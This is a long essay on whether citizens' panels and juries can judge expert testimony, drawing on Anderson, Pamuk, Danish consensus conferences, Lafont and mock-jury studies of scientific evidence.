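| Epistemic responsibility | Avoiding peer review, hiding data or methods, repeating refuted claims without a reply, promoting or associating with theories widely known to be baseless | None to see that a reply is missing; some to judge whether a reply is good |
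| Consensus | Reviews of published research, surveys of specialists, reports by leading scientific bodies | Little, if somebody reliable has compiled them |

Anderson ranks expertise on a scale of eight levels, from laypeople to the leaders of a field. A scientist with a doctorate in an unrelated subject is only on the third level. People who regularly publish research in the field are on the sixth, and the weight a witness deserves rises most steeply from that level upwards.

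Anderson's most original test is for what she calls dialogic irrationality. For example, someone who rejects evolution says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A palaeontologist describes a series of fossils that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the first speaker simply repeats the claim. Even people who know nothing about fossils can see that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist. But if the speaker had falsely replied that two of the animals were reptiles, the reply would have passed the test, because, as Anderson acknowledges, it has the form of a rational response. The test identifies people who ignore their critics, but a witness with a good lawyer would probably learn to respond to them.

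### Applying the tests to climate change

Anderson tested her criteria on the dispute over whether human activity is warming the planet, using only what an ordinary web search turned up in April 2010. Through Wikipedia, she found the historian Naomi Oreskes's 2004 survey of research papers. Three quarters of the papers endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, and none rejected it. The remaining quarter dealt with methods or the ancient climate and took no position. In a poll, 97% of the climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity was a significant cause of warming. The national science academies of 32 countries had endorsed the theory.

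The opposing side had the Oregon Petition, with 31,072 signatures, but only 3,697 of the signers claimed a degree in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences. Scientific American contacted a random sample of 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science and found one active researcher and six people who said they would no longer sign. People without technical knowledge can see that these signatures are poor evidence of a split among specialists.

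The dispute over the "hockey stick" graph is harder for laypeople to judge. In 1998 and 1999, climate scientists published a reconstruction of past temperatures that showed a steep recent rise. Two critics challenged it in 2003. The American National Academy of Sciences investigated and found errors but confirmed the main result, and one of the original researchers published a corrected version. Opponents kept alleging fraud without addressing the academy's findings or the correction. A layperson can see that they failed to respond, but only by trusting the academy's judgement that the errors did not matter. The indirect test therefore still depends on an expert's direct assessment, although that assessment is public and the expert is accountable for it.

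Climate change was also an unusually easy case, because scientists and volunteers had already collected the evidence of consensus. The philosopher Michael Fuerstein objected that a similar search on supply-side economics, the theory that tax cuts can stimulate growth, turns up confusing terminology and no clear report of what economists think. Anderson replied that economists do agree that tax cuts at the American rates of the time would not pay for themselves, and that knowledgeable people ought to make this easier to find. She thereby conceded that a layperson's success depends on someone having made the consensus easy to find. A panel's organisers could do this for the jurors, if the jurors had reason to trust them.

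### The problem of false balance

An adversarial hearing gives both sides a platform even when nearly all the evidence supports one of them. Anderson blames the same practice in journalism for some of the public's confusion about climate change. She cites an analysis in which nearly 60% of climate articles in The New York Times and The Washington Post suggested uncertainty about whether warming was happening or what caused it, compared with 9% in newspapers in New Zealand and Finland. People who saw "balanced" reports were less likely to believe in global warming, apparently because the reports led them to think scientists disagreed. Levie worries that Pamuk's court could also lend legitimacy to extreme views.

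Pamuk replies that the court would not hear every crank, and that unreasonable views that many people already hold are better refuted in a respectable forum than left to spread outside it. In a 2022 interview with Undark, *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts*, she adds that an open dispute shows people the limits of the disagreement. They might see scientists arguing about masks but not about whether vaccines work.

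That answer holds only if the witnesses are typical of their field. Petitioners would look for the most impressive scientist who agreed with them, and in a large profession they could usually find one. The jurors would see a few experts on each side and could not tell how many of their colleagues shared either view. The court could reduce this problem by telling the jurors at the start how specialists were divided, using the surveys and reviews that Anderson recommends.

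The wording of the question matters too. One question Pamuk suggests is which of three climate policies a government should adopt to meet a given emissions target by a certain year. People can take part in that debate without denying that the planet is warming. If a petition were about whether to abandon the target altogether, its supporters might well recruit a scientist who rejected the consensus.

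The research on news reports doesn't show how large the effect would be in a courtroom, where a weak witness faces cross-examination in front of jurors who have to listen.

### Jurors with opinions and governments that ignore them

Trial courts try to exclude jurors who have already made up their minds, but on lockdowns or climate policy that would exclude almost everybody. Pamuk doesn't want to exclude them, because she expects jurors to test the experts' claims against their own values. It is reasonable for jurors to apply their values, but those values can also affect whom they regard as an expert. In an experiment that Anderson describes, Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people photographs and strong academic credentials of supposed climate authors. When an author said that global warming was a high risk, 89% of people with egalitarian and communitarian values accepted the author as a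 trustworthy expert, but only 23% of those with hierarchical and individualist values did. When the same authors said that the risk was low, 51% of the first group and 86% of the second accepted them.

These participants had the information they needed for Anderson's easiest test, but many seem to have applied the test only to people they disagreed with. Anderson distinguishes the ability to judge experts from the disposition to use that ability, and thinks face-to-face discussion among people with different views can improve the disposition. She points to Deliberative Polls, which survey a random sample of people before and after they hear experts and discuss an issue. Participants often change their opinions in ways that reflect the information they received more than the groups they belong to. But Anderson calls her suggestions speculative, because researchers know more about such biases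 than about how to overcome them.

Pamuk relies partly on evidence from criminal trials. In a study of American juries in the 1950s and 1960s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that judges would have reached the same verdict as the jury in most cases. Szafrański (2022), a doctoral researcher in law at the London School of Economics, doubts that the finding applies to advisory verdicts on matters that divide a whole country, or to juries chosen differently from those of the 1950s. The finding also shows only that juries agree with judges, not that either is right. Hedlund worries that jurors who disagree about how much evidence is enough may be unable to agree on a verdict.

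If they do agree, the government may ignore them. Pamuk accepts this risk because she doesn't want to give a small group too much power. She thinks a verdict could still influence public opinion, either by showing that politicians were ignoring the majority or by strengthening a minority's case. When Levie mentioned the French citizens' convention on climate, many of whose proposals the government never adopted, Pamuk replied that it still had considerable impact. But she conceded that institutions could do more to hold politicians to their commitments.

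Her idea of a second court might help less than it seems. Suppose that, after a full hearing, 55% of the population would support a policy and 45% would oppose it. If each juror votes independently, a random jury of 15 will have a majority against the policy about 35% of the time. Two such juries would reach opposite verdicts about 45% of the time, so a government that disliked a close result would have a good chance of getting a different one from a second jury. With 99 jurors each, they would disagree about 27% of the time. A second hearing would be a much better check on a verdict with a large majority behind it.

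### Where Anderson and Pamuk disagree

Anderson advises laypeople to accept a consensus of trustworthy experts even if a few scientists dissent, and to suspend judgement until such a consensus exists. Pamuk wants the dissent heard because she thinks expert committees often conceal uncertainty by presenting a united front. Anderson treats a report by a leading scientific body as evidence of consensus, but Pamuk would want to know whether any of the body's members had disagreed.

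Pamuk and Anderson disagree less about the clearest cases. Pamuk accepts that there is a scientific consensus on climate change. Anderson recognises a consensus only when many researchers using different methods have converged on a conclusion, which a telephone poll of one committee in 1976 could not establish. They disagree more when a field is still divided. Anderson's advice to suspend judgement is sensible for a reader of the news, but a government that postpones a decision on closing schools keeps them open in the meantime. Pamuk designed her court for such decisions. Anderson's criteria can help its jurors discount an unqualified or evasive witness, but they don't help jurors choose between two good witnesses.

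The criteria could also help decide which dissenters deserve a hearing. Pamuk criticises John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor, for lobbying against lockdowns with a study of Covid-19 infections in California that had not yet passed peer review. She thinks the study was probably wrong. Ioannidis's scientific standing would place him high on Anderson's scale of expertise, but Anderson also counts going to politicians before convincing other experts as a sign of epistemic irresponsibility, and a juror could have found out that he had done this. Pamuk similarly asks dissenters to submit their work to the same scrutiny as mainstream science and to be open about their value judgements.

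Under either approach, the expert consensus is not enough to decide what to do. In early 2009, small tremors shook the Italian town of L'Aquila every day. A laboratory technician named Giampaolo Giuliani predicted a major earthquake from his measurements of radon gas, a method that scientists had repeatedly rejected. Seismologists at an official meeting thought a major earthquake unlikely but said they could not rule it out. An official then told the press there was no danger, and a few days later an earthquake killed 309 people. A jury using Anderson's criteria would have been right to dismiss Giuliani's method, even though the earthquake came. It could still have advised people to leave their homes, because the seismologists had not ruled out a disaster and the residents would bear the risk.

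## The case for panels that question experts without settling the dispute

A panel that can't choose between two good witnesses can still ask each what their conclusion depends on. Suppose two economists disagree about whether a motorway is worth its cost, and under questioning both admit that the answer depends on how they price an hour of a commuter's time. The panel still can't tell which economist is right, but it has shown a minister which assumption to examine, and it can say whether citizens would accept a decision based on that assumption. On this view, organisers should value lay panels for making experts explain themselves, and should not ask them for a verdict on the dispute.

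In *Evaluating Public Policy* (1995), the political scientist Frank Fischer explains that besides asking whether a policy meets its objectives, one can ask whether those objectives suit the situation, whether pursuing them is good for society, and which basic values should settle any remaining conflict. Scientific training helps mainly with the first question. For example, a study might correctly measure what people would pay to keep a marsh, while residents deny that payment is a sensible measure of its worth. In *Democracy and Expertise* (2009), Fischer wants experts to help citizens work through such questions instead of giving them the answers.

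Alfred Moore accepts, as Hardwig did, that citizens must rely on experts for most technical beliefs. In *Critical Elitism* (2017), he argues that this reliance is compatible with democracy as long as people can challenge the experts. Nobody will challenge most expert claims, but an expert who may have to defend one in public has a reason to prepare a defence. A panel can provide that public test. However, a lack of objections is reassuring only if somebody present knew enough to object.

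Mark Brown's *Science in Democracy* (2009) helps explain why such a panel should work alongside a parliament. Voters can choose and remove members of parliament, but they can do neither with people picked by lottery. A panel adds other things that representation needs, such as resemblance to the population and time to deliberate.

Klüver (1998), in *Consensus conferences and technological animals*, made the bolder claim that the Danish panels did as good a job as an ethicist and had a political credibility no single academic could match. Politicians sometimes sided with the panels on what the public would accept. After a 1987 conference on gene technology, Denmark's parliament decided not to fund work on animals in a research programme. After a 1989 conference, it opposed irradiating any food except dry spices.

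### The 2003 conference on environmental economics

Blok studied a panel that examined environmental economics, a field of expertise rather than a technology. Environmental economists put a money value on things such as clean water so that governments can compare a policy's benefits with its costs. The Danish government elected in 2001 had promised "more environment for money". In 2002 it created an institute to do these analyses, led by Bjørn Lomborg, a statistician whom environmentalists strongly opposed. Some scientists and left-of-centre politicians suspected that the institute existed to justify spending cuts.

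The Danish Board of Technology held a four-day consensus conference on the subject in May 2003. Nine of the 19 experts were economists, and seven of them specialised in environmental economics. The others were three natural scientists, three political scientists, a member of parliament, an environmental sociologist, a representative of the national ethics council and one from a nature conservation group. The organisers invited no self-declared ecological economists, although several worked in Denmark. Ecological economists typically doubt that manufactured goods can replace what nature provides.

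The citizens' questions obliged the economists to justify methods that they normally discuss among themselves. But the most damaging challenges came from other experts, and one of these concerned the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which economists reduce the value of future costs and benefits. At a rate r, damage D that occurs in t years counts today as

D / (1 + r)^t.

Damage of 1 million kroner in a hundred years is worth about 370,000 kroner today at a discount rate of 1%, 52,000 at 3% and 2,900 at 6%. Spending 100,000 kroner now to prevent it is therefore worthwhile at 1% but not at 3%.

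The environmental sociologist proposed a rate of zero. She knew this would wreck the economists' calculations, and their replies showed the panel how widely they disagreed about the right rate. She had experience with the surveys economists use to find out what people would pay for an environmental benefit, so they couldn't dismiss her as an outsider. She also described the limits of the reasoning behind those surveys, which treat people as consumers more than as citizens.

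One of the natural scientists attacked the economists' treatment of uncertainty, which dealt mostly with missing data. He talked about harms that nobody had yet thought to look for, and recommended the precautionary principle, which allows a government to act against a possible serious harm before the proof is complete.

### Where the economists kept their authority

The citizens organised their questions in a way that helped the economists. They separated ethics and culture from the scientific questions, which mostly had economists explain methods and others discuss values. Blok thinks this made the weaknesses of environmental economics look like technical faults that better data could repair. The separation also made politics seem to begin only after the economists had finished, although choosing a discount rate partly means deciding how much future generations matter.

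Several economists blamed the uncertainties on gaps in natural science. One argued that even a very uncertain number was better than none, because it made the environment count in political decisions. The speaker from the conservation group warned that pricing could turn nature into a commodity, and the one from the ethics council spoke about rationality and romanticism. Blok judged that the economists could easily dismiss both as too vague.

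The organisers had also narrowed the choice in advance. They wanted to avoid a for-or-against quarrel over environmental economics, so they asked about its strengths and weaknesses, and their information material assumed that its influence would grow. Blok thinks this helps to explain why the final document was a "yes, but". It accepted environmental economics as a useful practical tool on certain conditions, and summed up the panel's attitude as "money isn't everything—our environment is precious".

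| What troubled the panel | What it wanted |
|---|---|
| Economists disagreed about the discount rate and when to use their methods | An established consensus, to make manipulation harder |
| The results were very uncertain | A clear public statement of the uncertainties in every analysis |
| Economists had a narrow view of people and the world | Sociologists, psychologists and medical experts to help design and check the studies |
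| Economists might end up deciding ethical questions | Politicians to set the goals, with weight on the precautionary principle |

Although the panel was sceptical, it wanted experts from other disciplines to check the economists and did not ask for lay people to join those experts.

The conference did little to bring the two sides together. The project coordinator told Blok that the citizens lost some respect for the economists because they seemed unable to listen. Some of the economists complained afterwards that the citizens would not listen. The coordinator also called it unusual that the parliamentary group on environmental policy never discussed the document.

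Blok watched the public sessions, read the documents and interviewed the coordinator, but had no access to the panel's private discussions. He can show that some of the sociologist's points reappeared almost word for word in the final document, but not whether the members had tested her arguments or just found her the most compelling speaker. This uncertainty matters less for a panel that only questions experts than for a jury. A reader of the document learns that the results depend on a disputed rate, and can confirm this by asking two economists, without trusting the panel's grasp of economics.

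### What experts told the gene therapy panel about patents

Questioning works less well when the experts all give the same incomplete answer. In September 1995, eleven citizens, by Participedia's count, met in a Copenhagen theatre to assess gene therapy, which treats disease by putting genetic material into a patient's cells. According to the Danish Board of Technology's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (1995), the organisers wanted to know whether the citizens thought Denmark should allow it, and also asked whether it would be expensive. Patents can raise the price by giving a company a monopoly. The experts told the panel that patents could not cover medical treatments, and referred to Danish practice.

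That was right about treatment on the body, but it left out a lot. *Patent på menneskegener* (Hejbøl, 1997) explains that the Danish and European patent offices had already granted patents on human genes, several of them in Denmark since 1990. EU governments had also agreed a draft directive in February 1994, with Denmark voting against. The draft ruled out patents on treating the human body but allowed them on therapeutic methods used outside the body.

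This was a large exception for gene therapy. In more than half of the trials then under way, doctors removed a patient's cells, altered them and put them back, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Geneticists Get Sweeping Patent* (1995). The article reported on a broad American patent on that technique, issued six months before the Copenhagen conference. A narrower European patent from 1991 covered altering the cells that line organs. The German company Boehringer Ingelheim tried to have it revoked but failed, according to BioWorld's *Somatix ex vivo gene therapy patent survives challenge*. European patents apply only in the countries the applicant names, so this one may not have covered Denmark.

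The law then moved further from what the panel might have understood. A 1998 EU directive, which Denmark put into national law in May 2000, allows a patent on an isolated human gene even if the gene is identical to the one in the body. BIOSAM Informerer's *Patent på mennesker* (2003) reports that the geneticist Torben Kruse criticised the American company Myriad Genetics at a seminar for the Danish parliament. Myriad had patents on two genes linked to breast and ovarian cancer, and on tests for mutations in them. Kruse feared that Danish hospitals would have to send blood samples to Myriad's laboratories, and that the company's methods would miss mutations particular to one country, as they had in the Netherlands. Danish and Belgian geneticists had filed an objection with the European Patent Office.

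The Myriad dispute was about tests, so it doesn't make the experts' statement about treatments false. But a citizen who heard in 1995 that patents could not cover treatments might reasonably have concluded that no company could control gene therapy. A patent lawyer could have corrected that impression in one sentence. Citizens who have never heard of the exception for methods outside the body are unlikely to ask about it, or to notice that they need another witness.

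### Lafont's objection

Even a panel that asks excellent questions has to persuade people who were not there. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that those people have no good reason to defer to its conclusions. Supporters of mini-publics say the members resemble the public and have studied the issue, but Lafont points out that the studying undermines the resemblance. If the members changed their minds, their new opinions are no longer those of the public, and people who haven't heard the evidence can't tell whether it would have persuaded them too.

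Ireland's assembly voted 50 to 39 to replace or amend the article on abortion. A voter who knew only that the members were typical citizens would have had to estimate about a 44% chance of siding with the minority after attending the same five weekends. A voter who believed that abortion was always wrong had reason to expect to side with the 12 members who wanted to keep the article. Neither voter had a reason to adopt the majority's view just because most members held it.

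Lafont thinks democracies should treat a panel's conclusions as a contribution to public debate. A panel can show that a law conflicts with what citizens think once they have studied it, or draw attention to an issue that politicians have neglected. She objects to panels whose recommendations replace the public's judgement. That objection largely doesn't apply to a panel that publishes experts' assumptions for others to argue about.

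Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren offer a different defence in *Two Trust-Based Uses of Minipublics in Democratic Systems* (2012). Nobody has time to study every issue, so people rely on parties, campaigners and friends to tell them what matters. A panel whose members have no stake in the outcome could be a better source. Warren and John Gastil (2015) apply this idea to Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review. A panel of about two dozen voters studied a ballot measure for several days, then wrote a page for the official voters' pamphlet with its main findings and the arguments on each side. Voters could use the findings and still reject the panel majority's opinion of the measure.

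This reply is convincing only if the findings are reliable, and neither people's trust in a panel nor its members' lack of a financial interest shows that they are. Having no financial interest is a reason to believe that the members are honest, but the gene therapy panel could have repeated the assurance about patents in good faith. Independent specialists could provide better evidence by checking a series of panel statements for errors and serious omissions. Organisers could also run two panels on the same question, with different members and witnesses, to see whether they identified the same disputed assumptions. A harder test would be to give a panel testimony with a known gap and record whether the members found it.

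### What an agreed document leaves out

Even under ideal conditions, a unanimous document from a panel of 14 is a weak answer to Lafont's point about minorities, because it is only weak evidence that someone outside the panel would come to accept the conclusion too. Suppose 10% of the public would still reject the conclusion after the same hearings. A random panel of 14 would include none of them about 23% of the time. If 20% would reject it, the figure is about 4%. Unanimity is therefore some evidence against widespread disagreement, but only if each member would have said the same in private. People who have to produce a joint text by the end of a conference may accept a sentence because they are tired or outnumbered.

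The 2003 document may not have been a consensus in Perko's sense, which excludes bargains, since Blok thought it was probably a product of negotiation and compromise. Its "yes, but" would have suited both members who thought economists could easily meet the conditions and members who thought they never would. Readers can't tell how many members held each view.

Yet the document openly stated that economists disagreed about the discount rate. The panel's remedy, that economists agree on a single rate to prevent manipulation, is more worrying because later reports might then show one result and no sign of the dispute. Publishing each result at several rates would also make manipulation harder, and would keep the dispute visible. Blok concludes that consensus may be too ambitious in the most stubborn controversies, and that such conferences do more good by exposing experts' disagreements.

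In *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), John Beatty and Moore suggest how a group can take a joint position without pretending to be unanimous. Writing about scientists, they argue that demanding unanimity discourages people from reporting dissent honestly. They propose instead that members let a conclusion stand as the group's position because they respect how the group reached it, and that the report state who still disagrees and why. The Danish panel could have accepted environmental economics as its position this way, and recorded how many members would never put a price on a human life.

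## Whether lay judges follow the evidence or the witness

A record of who dissented shows how far a panel agreed, but not whether the majority followed the evidence or simply liked one witness more. We can learn little about this from citizens' assemblies, because they seldom vote on questions with known answers. Psychologists who study courts have learned more by staging trials for volunteers, known as mock jurors, and writing the experts' testimony themselves. They therefore know which expert has the better evidence, and can change one feature of a witness at a time.

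### Content and surface cues

A listener can judge expert testimony by its content, for instance by asking whether the rats in a study received a realistic dose. The listener can also go by surface cues such as the expert's doctorate, fee or confident manner. Judging content takes effort and some ability, so psychologists expect people to rely on surface cues when testimony is hard to follow.

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 mock jurors a videotaped trial in which two scientists testified about whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, could have caused the plaintiff's illness. The researchers varied the complexity of the testimony and the strength of the expert's credentials. Better credentials made the expert more persuasive only when the testimony was highly complex. When it was simpler, jurors relied mainly on its content.

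The experiment was small, with only 13 or 14 people seeing each of the four versions of the trial. The jurors may also have been reasonable to rely on credentials. Anderson recommends credentials as evidence, and a person who can't follow the testimony may have little else to go on.

More recent work suggests that credentials matter less than the explanation. In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) ran three mock-jury studies with 1,853 people, using an expert on touch DNA, the traces people leave on things they handle. They varied the expert's degree, gender and direct contact with the evidence, and none of these consistently changed the verdicts. The only consistent predictor was how satisfying the jurors found the explanation. Judging the explanation is better than judging the degree, but people can find an explanation satisfying without being able to tell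 whether it is correct, so an expert who explains a bad study well could still persuade them.

### Flaws that jurors miss

Suppose a psychologist cites a study to claim that leading questions distort children's memories. If the study has no control group, every child heard leading questions, so nobody knows how many would have made mistakes anyway. If it has a confound, the children who heard leading questions also differed from the others in another way, perhaps by being younger. If the interviewers knew which children were expected to make mistakes, they may have nudged those children toward them, which is experimenter bias.

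In the experiment reported in *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), 223 people eligible for jury service read a case about child sexual abuse. The defence expert described his own study of witness memory and suggestibility, which was either sound or had one of three flaws, namely no control group, a confound, or a biased experimenter. Readers rated the sound study higher than the one without a control group, but not reliably higher than the other two.

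Lawyers and judges have similar trouble. The psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera, who ran many of these experiments, reviews them in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*. She and a colleague asked judges whether they would admit a psychologist's testimony in a sexual harassment case, and the quality of the research did not affect their decisions. When lawyers read the same materials, 95% said they would try to exclude the testimony, regardless of the quality of the research. They also questioned the design of the good study as often as that of the flawed ones. Cross-examination by such lawyers would not help jurors much. Pamuk's plan to have experts question each other would at least give the job to people who can recognise a confound.

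Even people who notice a study's quality may not use it in their decision. *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from 360 people, half of whom had doctorates. They read short criminal cases in which a memory study cast doubt on the evidence against the suspect. In one version of the experiment, laypeople's average confidence in the research was 68 out of 100 when the study had about 1,000 participants and 53 when it had about 10. People with doctorates had more confidence in replications, which repeat an earlier study, and meta-analyses, which combine many studies, than in first studies, but laypeople did not.

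None of these differences in quality clearly affected how guilty either group thought the suspect was. The effect should perhaps be small, because a memory study can weaken only part of the case against someone. Still, a study of 10 people should weaken the case less than a study of 1,000, and the verdicts of participants who had just recognised this difference did not reflect it.

### A strong study against a weak one

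Jurors have to agree with one another as well as choose between experts. *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) studied both with 192 students in 32 juries of six. In the staged trial, a man claimed that exposure to PCBs at work had caused his colon cancer. One expert presented a published, peer-reviewed rat study with a control group and a realistic dosing method. The opposing expert's study had none of these strengths.

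The researchers gave the two experts similar credentials, fees and histories of testifying, and varied which side had the stronger study, so that surface cues could not indicate the right verdict. They counted a verdict as accurate if it matched the stronger study.

Every jury heard both experts attacked over their credentials, fees and how often they testified. Half of the juries also heard a cross-examination that exposed the flaws in the weak study, and their members were more confident in the accurate verdict. These jurors also became better at telling the two experts apart, not just more suspicious of experts. After up to half an hour of discussion, their average rating of the weak expert's credibility had fallen from 4.5 to 3.5 on a six-point scale, while the strong expert's had risen from 4.5 to 5.1.

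In the other juries, discussion seemed to make jurors less accurate if they had reported, weeks earlier, that they did not much enjoy hard thinking. The evidence is weak, because the decline narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and average accuracy rose by about the same amount in both sets of juries.

Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the accurate verdict. About a fifth ran out of time, and the rest agreed on the wrong one. This poor record is hard to reconcile with the jurors' individual answers after discussion, which averaged about 17 on a scale from 1 (certain of the wrong verdict) to 22 (certain of the right one). It would therefore be unwise to treat 13 in 32 as the usual success rate for lay juries.

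In the recordings, 80% of the jurors' 1,642 comments about the experts concerned the content of the testimony and 14% concerned surface cues. But juries that spent a larger share of their comments on surface cues were more likely to reach the accurate verdict. Salerno and colleagues think that jurors who had understood the science used these cues to persuade those who had not. This is only a plausible hypothesis, because there were so few juries and the result was borderline. If it is right, some jurors vote for the better expert for a bad reason, and a verdict may be unanimous even though few jurors understood the evidence.

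### Two hairs in a sweatshirt

*Science in the Jury Box* (Hans, Kaye and colleagues, 2007) studied a more realistic group, 480 people who had reported for jury duty in Wilmington, Delaware. The participants sat in juries of eight and watched a videotaped armed robbery trial. Police had found two hairs in the hood of the robber's sweatshirt, and the hairs' mitochondrial DNA matched the defendant's. People inherit this DNA only from their mothers, and unlike the DNA in the cell nucleus, it isn't unique to one person.

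The jurors did well on facts that nobody disputed. On average they answered 5.6 of eight factual questions correctly before deliberating and 5.8 afterwards. The researchers also planted a false lead, a half-brother with the same father as the defendant but a different mother. Neither the experts nor the lawyers explained why this man's DNA would not be expected to match, but 90% of jurors worked it out.

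The jurors had more trouble where the experts disagreed. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Can Jury Trial Innovations Improve Juror Understanding of DNA Evidence?* (2005), the prosecution's expert thought only 6 men in a local population of 29,000 would have matching DNA. The defence expert put the number who could have left the hairs at 57. She pointed out that the mitochondrial DNA in one person's body can vary slightly, so men whose DNA nearly matched should count too. The prosecutor replied that this was irrelevant because the defendant's own DNA showed no such variation. That was a mistake, because the dispute was about how many other men could have left the hairs. About two thirds of the jurors got this point right in a questionnaire, but some repeated the prosecutor's mistake in the recorded discussions.

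The prosecutor also argued that, since the test excluded 99.98% of white men, there was only a 0.02% chance that the defendant was innocent. A number of jurors accepted this. But if six men match and nothing else distinguishes them, the chance that the hairs came from any one of them is

1 / 6, or about 17%.

If 57 men could have left the hairs, the DNA alone puts the chance that the defendant left them at less than 2%. The jurors then had to combine this with the other evidence, including a scar on the defendant's cheek and a large roll of cash. Some mistakenly agreed with the defence lawyer that the DNA was worthless because other men could have left the hairs. But even on the defence expert's figures, the test had reduced the number of possible men from 29,000 to 57.

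Jurors with more education and more courses in science and mathematics scored higher, while those with more reservations about science scored lower. About a quarter thought it at least somewhat likely that something had contaminated the samples, although neither side had argued this. Overall, the jurors could learn unfamiliar biology and draw sensible conclusions from it, but they were less reliable on the point that divided the experts, as one would expect from Hand's paradox.

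### When an opposing expert helps

An opposing expert can show jurors a real flaw, so that they trust bad evidence less and good evidence as much as before, or can make them doubt everything they hear. The two effects are easy to confuse because both reduce the influence of a bad expert, but general doubt also reduces the influence of a good one.

Hans describes an experiment in which Lora Levett and Kovera varied the quality of the defence expert's research and whether jurors heard an opposing expert. Jurors who heard one became more sceptical of expert testimony in general, even when the defence expert's research was good. In another of Kovera's experiments, the opposing expert used a visual demonstration to take jurors through each flaw and explain how it undermined the conclusion. These jurors did become better at telling good research from bad.

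| What jurors heard | Effect |
|---|---|
| Cross-examination about a missing control group | Helped jurors recognise the flaw |
| Cross-examination about a measure that did not capture what it was meant to | Did not help |
| Cross-examination about an unreliable psychological test | Did not help |
| An opposing expert without a visual demonstration | Made jurors doubt both experts |
| An opposing expert with a visual demonstration of the flaws | Helped jurors judge the research |

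A missing control group is probably the easiest of these flaws to explain, because anyone can see that a comparison needs something to compare with. A questionnaire that doesn't measure what its designer says it does is a more abstract problem.

Simply contradicting a fingerprint expert can be effective. *Battling to a Draw* (2025), a summary from CSAFE, an American research centre for forensic statistics, describes an experiment by Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett with 1,716 participants. Some heard only the prosecution's fingerprint expert, and others also heard a defence expert. According to Hans, the defence expert could neutralise the fingerprint evidence by saying that the print was too poor for a definite judgement, or that it excluded the defendant. Testimony about the error rates of fingerprint examination in general worked less well.

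People tend to think fingerprint experts are infallible, so some doubt is healthy. But the jurors could not inspect the print themselves, and they discounted the prosecution's evidence because someone with the right title had contradicted it. An expert who wrongly called a clear print poor might have had the same effect. In a dispute over a chemical, a company could benefit from the same reaction if its expert left panel members thinking that nobody knew whether the product was safe, without having to convince them that it was.

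### Real juries and their judges

Researchers can't look up the right verdict in a real trial, so they compare juries' decisions with judges'. Hans reports that in the study by Kalven and Zeisel that Pamuk relies on, judge and jury agreed in 78% of criminal trials and 78% of civil ones. When they disagreed in a criminal case, the judge would usually have convicted. Juries seem to want more evidence than judges do before they find someone guilty.

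Agreement of 78% is compatible with very different levels of accuracy. Suppose that judge and jury each reach the right verdict with probability p and make their mistakes independently. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

P(agreement) = p² + (1 − p)².

If a judge and jury agree in 78% of trials, are equally accurate, and are right more often than not, each must be right about 87% of the time, provided their mistakes are independent. But they hear the same witnesses, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that in 100 trials, a persuasive expert misleads both of them in 20, both are right in 58, and they disagree in 22. If each is right in half of those 22, they still agree in 78% of trials, but each is right in only 69%.

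Judges may well make the same mistakes as jurors. Hans cites research in which judges relied on many of the same mental shortcuts as people without legal training. Only about 7% of American federal judges majored in science or technology.

Hans puts more weight on two other findings. The strength of the evidence predicts verdicts better than any other factor studied, and judges and juries disagree no more often in complex trials than in simple ones. If jurors' confusion caused most disagreements, complex trials should produce more of them. This is a fair argument if judges cope better with complexity than jurors do, but if both struggle, they could keep agreeing while both got worse. The measure of evidence strength has a similar limitation because it comes from judges and jurors who heard the trial, not from independent scientists.

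Shari Diamond and her colleagues studied 50 civil trials in Arizona, where jurors can submit questions for witnesses. Jurors submitted 257 questions for experts. Fewer than 6% were about credentials or experience, while a third were about causation. Video recordings of the deliberations show jurors trying to work out whether the experts were right. Those who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence. These jurors were clearly following the content, though the recordings can't show whether they judged it correctly.

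Richard Lempert reviewed 13 complex trials and considered 11 of the verdicts highly or moderately defensible. He blamed the lawyers and judges for much of what went wrong in the other two. In one, several people with asbestosis, a lung disease, sued together. Their expert testified that the disease gets progressively worse, and the defence called nobody to explain that its course varies. The jury therefore awarded damages as if every plaintiff would become as ill as the worst affected. Like the Danish panel on gene therapy, these jurors reasoned sensibly from incomplete testimony. In the other, about polluted groundwater, the jurors asked the judge to explain a question on the verdict form and received a confusing answer. They misinterpreted the question and gave inconsistent answers, and a court overturned the verdict.

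### Jurors who want a particular answer

People also judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Hans describes an early experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, including detailed descriptions of their methods. One study found that executions deter crime, and the other found that they do not. Each group found the study that supported its own view more convincing, and the groups disagreed more after reading both studies than before.

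Training does not prevent this bias. In a later experiment, law students and state judges also rated death penalty research more highly when the results suited them. In a study of climate change, people who knew more about science were more biased in evaluating the evidence, perhaps because knowledge makes it easier to find fault with an unwelcome result. These findings weaken the case for replacing lay jurors with specially educated ones, even though education helped people understand the DNA evidence.

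The best results from mock trials may be too optimistic for a panel on a subject like abortion, migration or nuclear power. Many people already have strong feelings about these subjects, whereas few mock jurors can have had any about PCBs or mitochondrial DNA. A panel might do better on a technical question that nobody has yet connected with a political side.

### Notes, questions and tutorials

The DNA experiment in Delaware also tested four ways to help jurors understand the evidence. Some jurors could take notes, and some could submit questions to an outside DNA expert through the judge. Some received a step-by-step checklist for working through the evidence, and some received a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary. Ten juries had no aids, and the other fifty had various combinations.

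According to the National Institute of Justice, jurors with aids did not understand the DNA evidence significantly better than jurors with none. When the researchers instead compared everyone who had a particular aid with everyone who lacked it, jurors with notebooks or checklists did better on some tests, but taking notes and asking questions made no difference. Jurors who used their notebook or checklist also outperformed those who ignored it, though they may have been more diligent to begin with.

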